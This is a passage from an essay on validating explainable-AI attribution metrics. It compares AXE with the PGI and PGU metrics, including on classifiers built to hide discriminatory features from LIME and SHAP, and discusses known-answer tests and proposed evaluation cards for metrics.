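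Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, ignoring x₂, and the data form four equal clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). If an explanation for the input (2, 2) ranks x₁ first, AXE compares the input with neighbours whose x₁ is also near 2, and the model outputs 1 for all of them. If the explanation ranks x₂ first, the neighbours come from two clusters, and the model outputs 0 for about half of them. AXE therefore scores the first explanation near 1 and the second near 0.5.

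A metric that adds noise to the top feature and measures the change in output can miss this difference. If the noise is too small to push x₁ below zero, the output never changes, and both explanations score 0. Noise large enough to cross that boundary is more likely to create unrealistic records.

Rawal and colleagues then tried AXE on models that use a 2019 attack that can hide discrimination from an auditor. On real records, each model decides only by a protected feature, such as race or sex. On the artificial records that LIME or SHAP generates, it uses a harmless feature instead, so the explanation shows the harmless feature as the most important. They built ten such models from credit and criminal justice data and checked whether each metric scored explanations naming the protected feature above those naming the harmless one.

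AXE passed all ten checks. PGI, which alters the top feature and rewards a large change in output, failed three, and PGU, which alters the unimportant features and rewards a small change, failed seven. On one credit model, the false explanation scored higher than the correct one under PGI (0.148 versus 0.032) but lower under AXE (0.680 versus 1.000).

PGI did worse than its three failures suggest. On two of the criminal justice models where it passed, it scored explanations naming an irrelevant feature other than the planted decoys more than ten times as high as the correct ones. The check didn't count this as an error because it compared the correct explanation only with those naming the decoys.

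This experiment is strong evidence against the two sensitivity metrics, but it is also a test on known answers, because the researchers could identify the false explanations only by knowing which feature the models used. AXE doesn't need known answers when someone applies it to an ordinary model, but the argument for validating metrics doesn't require them at that stage either.

The objections to existing answer keys are partly right. A linear model's coefficients correctly describe the effect of a small change, which is the same for every input, but they don't show how much each feature contributed to one person's result. The complaint about the weights (0.99, 0.98) applies to formulas that discard the sizes of the scores, but a formula that kept the sizes would distinguish the two models.

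AXE needs testing on more known answers. Suppose a model uses only feature a, and b is always a copy of a. An explanation that puts b first gets a perfect AXE score, because b predicts the output just as well. That score is right if a good explanation is one that helps people predict the model, as Rawal and colleagues hold, but wrong if the explanation must be faithful to the features the model uses. Their ten models didn't cover this case. Explanations naming the decoys never scored above 0.765, so no decoy was a close substitute for the protected feature.

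AXE also ignores the signs of attributions. In the AXE paper's example of a patient whom a network classifies as diabetic, SHAP gives body mass index a negative attribution and Integrated Gradients gives it a positive one. AXE scores SHAP at 1.0 and Integrated Gradients at 0.8, but reversing any sign would leave both scores unchanged, so they can't show which method is right about body mass index.

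### Whether results carry over to real models

Tomsett and colleagues, who tried the procedure themselves, raise the most serious objection to it. In early experiments, they used rules to generate images like those in tests of human visual reasoning, so that they would know the correct saliency maps. This restricted them to very simple models, and they dropped the approach because the results didn't indicate how the methods and metrics would behave on more complex models and datasets.

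They mention this only in a footnote and give no figures, so we can't tell how large the differences were. Deletion tests go wrong on photographs because features can replace each other and networks respond unpredictably to images with holes. A small model with a few independent inputs may have neither problem, which would plausibly explain the differences. On f = 3a + b, for example, setting a to zero changes the output by exactly what a contributed, so a deletion test works perfectly. But its success there is almost no evidence that it works on a network that classifies birds.

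Validation therefore has to include models that can fail in the same ways as the user's. Known answers are available for realistic models too. The networks that Zhou and colleagues trained to rely on watermarks were ordinary image classifiers, and the deceptive models in the AXE experiment ran on real credit and court data. A hospital could go further and plant a marker in its own X-rays, assign the labels by coin toss as Zhou and colleagues did, train a network with the same architecture as its own model, and check whether the metric identifies the maps that highlight the marker. It would learn how the metric responds to its own images and type of network.

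The original network would still differ from the test network. A printed marker is small and sharp, while signs of lung disease may be faint and spread out, and a metric might work well only for features like the marker. The hospital could vary the marker's size, contrast and position to see when the metric starts to fail.

Researchers can also run some checks of a metric on the original network, because these don't require knowing the correct score for every pixel. If photographs against different backgrounds show that a classifier relies on the animal, as in the earlier example of the wolf and the husky, the metric should score a map that highlights the animal above one that highlights the background.

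Researchers can measure whether simple tests predict how well metrics perform on trained networks. For neuron descriptions, the tests predicted this fairly well, since the metrics that passed the two label tests also did best on trained neurons. Tomsett and colleagues found the opposite for saliency maps. Neither result answers the question for attribution metrics in general, and a comparable study would need to rank the same metrics on both simple and trained models.

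### Recording a metric's known failures

Results like these help only if people who use a metric can find them. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys and found that papers often introduce metrics without stating which property they measure or when the results are valid. They propose that every paper introducing a metric include a short card, in a standard format, listing what the metric is supposed to measure, what it assumes, what evidence supports it and how it relates to other metrics.

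Two unusual fields are "gaming risk", which describes how a method could get a high score without better explanations, and "known failure cases", which lists conditions that produce misleading results. In the example card for the deletion test, the gaming risk is that a method could select features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, so the output drops for the wrong reason. The known failure is that a model may fall back on a correlated feature that the tester hasn't removed.

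A card that a metric's inventors write when they introduce it can't include what others discover later. Four years after ROAR was introduced, researchers described how the shape of the removed area distorts it, and the effect of blurring was described several years after that. Someone would have to keep the cards up to date, but Gipiškis and Kurasova don't say who. They suggest a machine-readable format that would make the cards easier to collect.

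The card's field for validation evidence covers the metric's sensitivity to its settings, its stability and its correlation with related metrics. These concern reliability or agreement, so a metric could do well on all of them and still score wrong explanations above correct ones. The card has no field for results on models with known answers.

The example card describes a high deletion score as a good result, but the score is the area under the output curve, so lower is better. For the earlier model 0.6p + 0.2q + 0.1r, deleting the features in the correct order gives an area of 0.325, and deleting them in reverse gives 0.575. Working through this case would have revealed the mistake.
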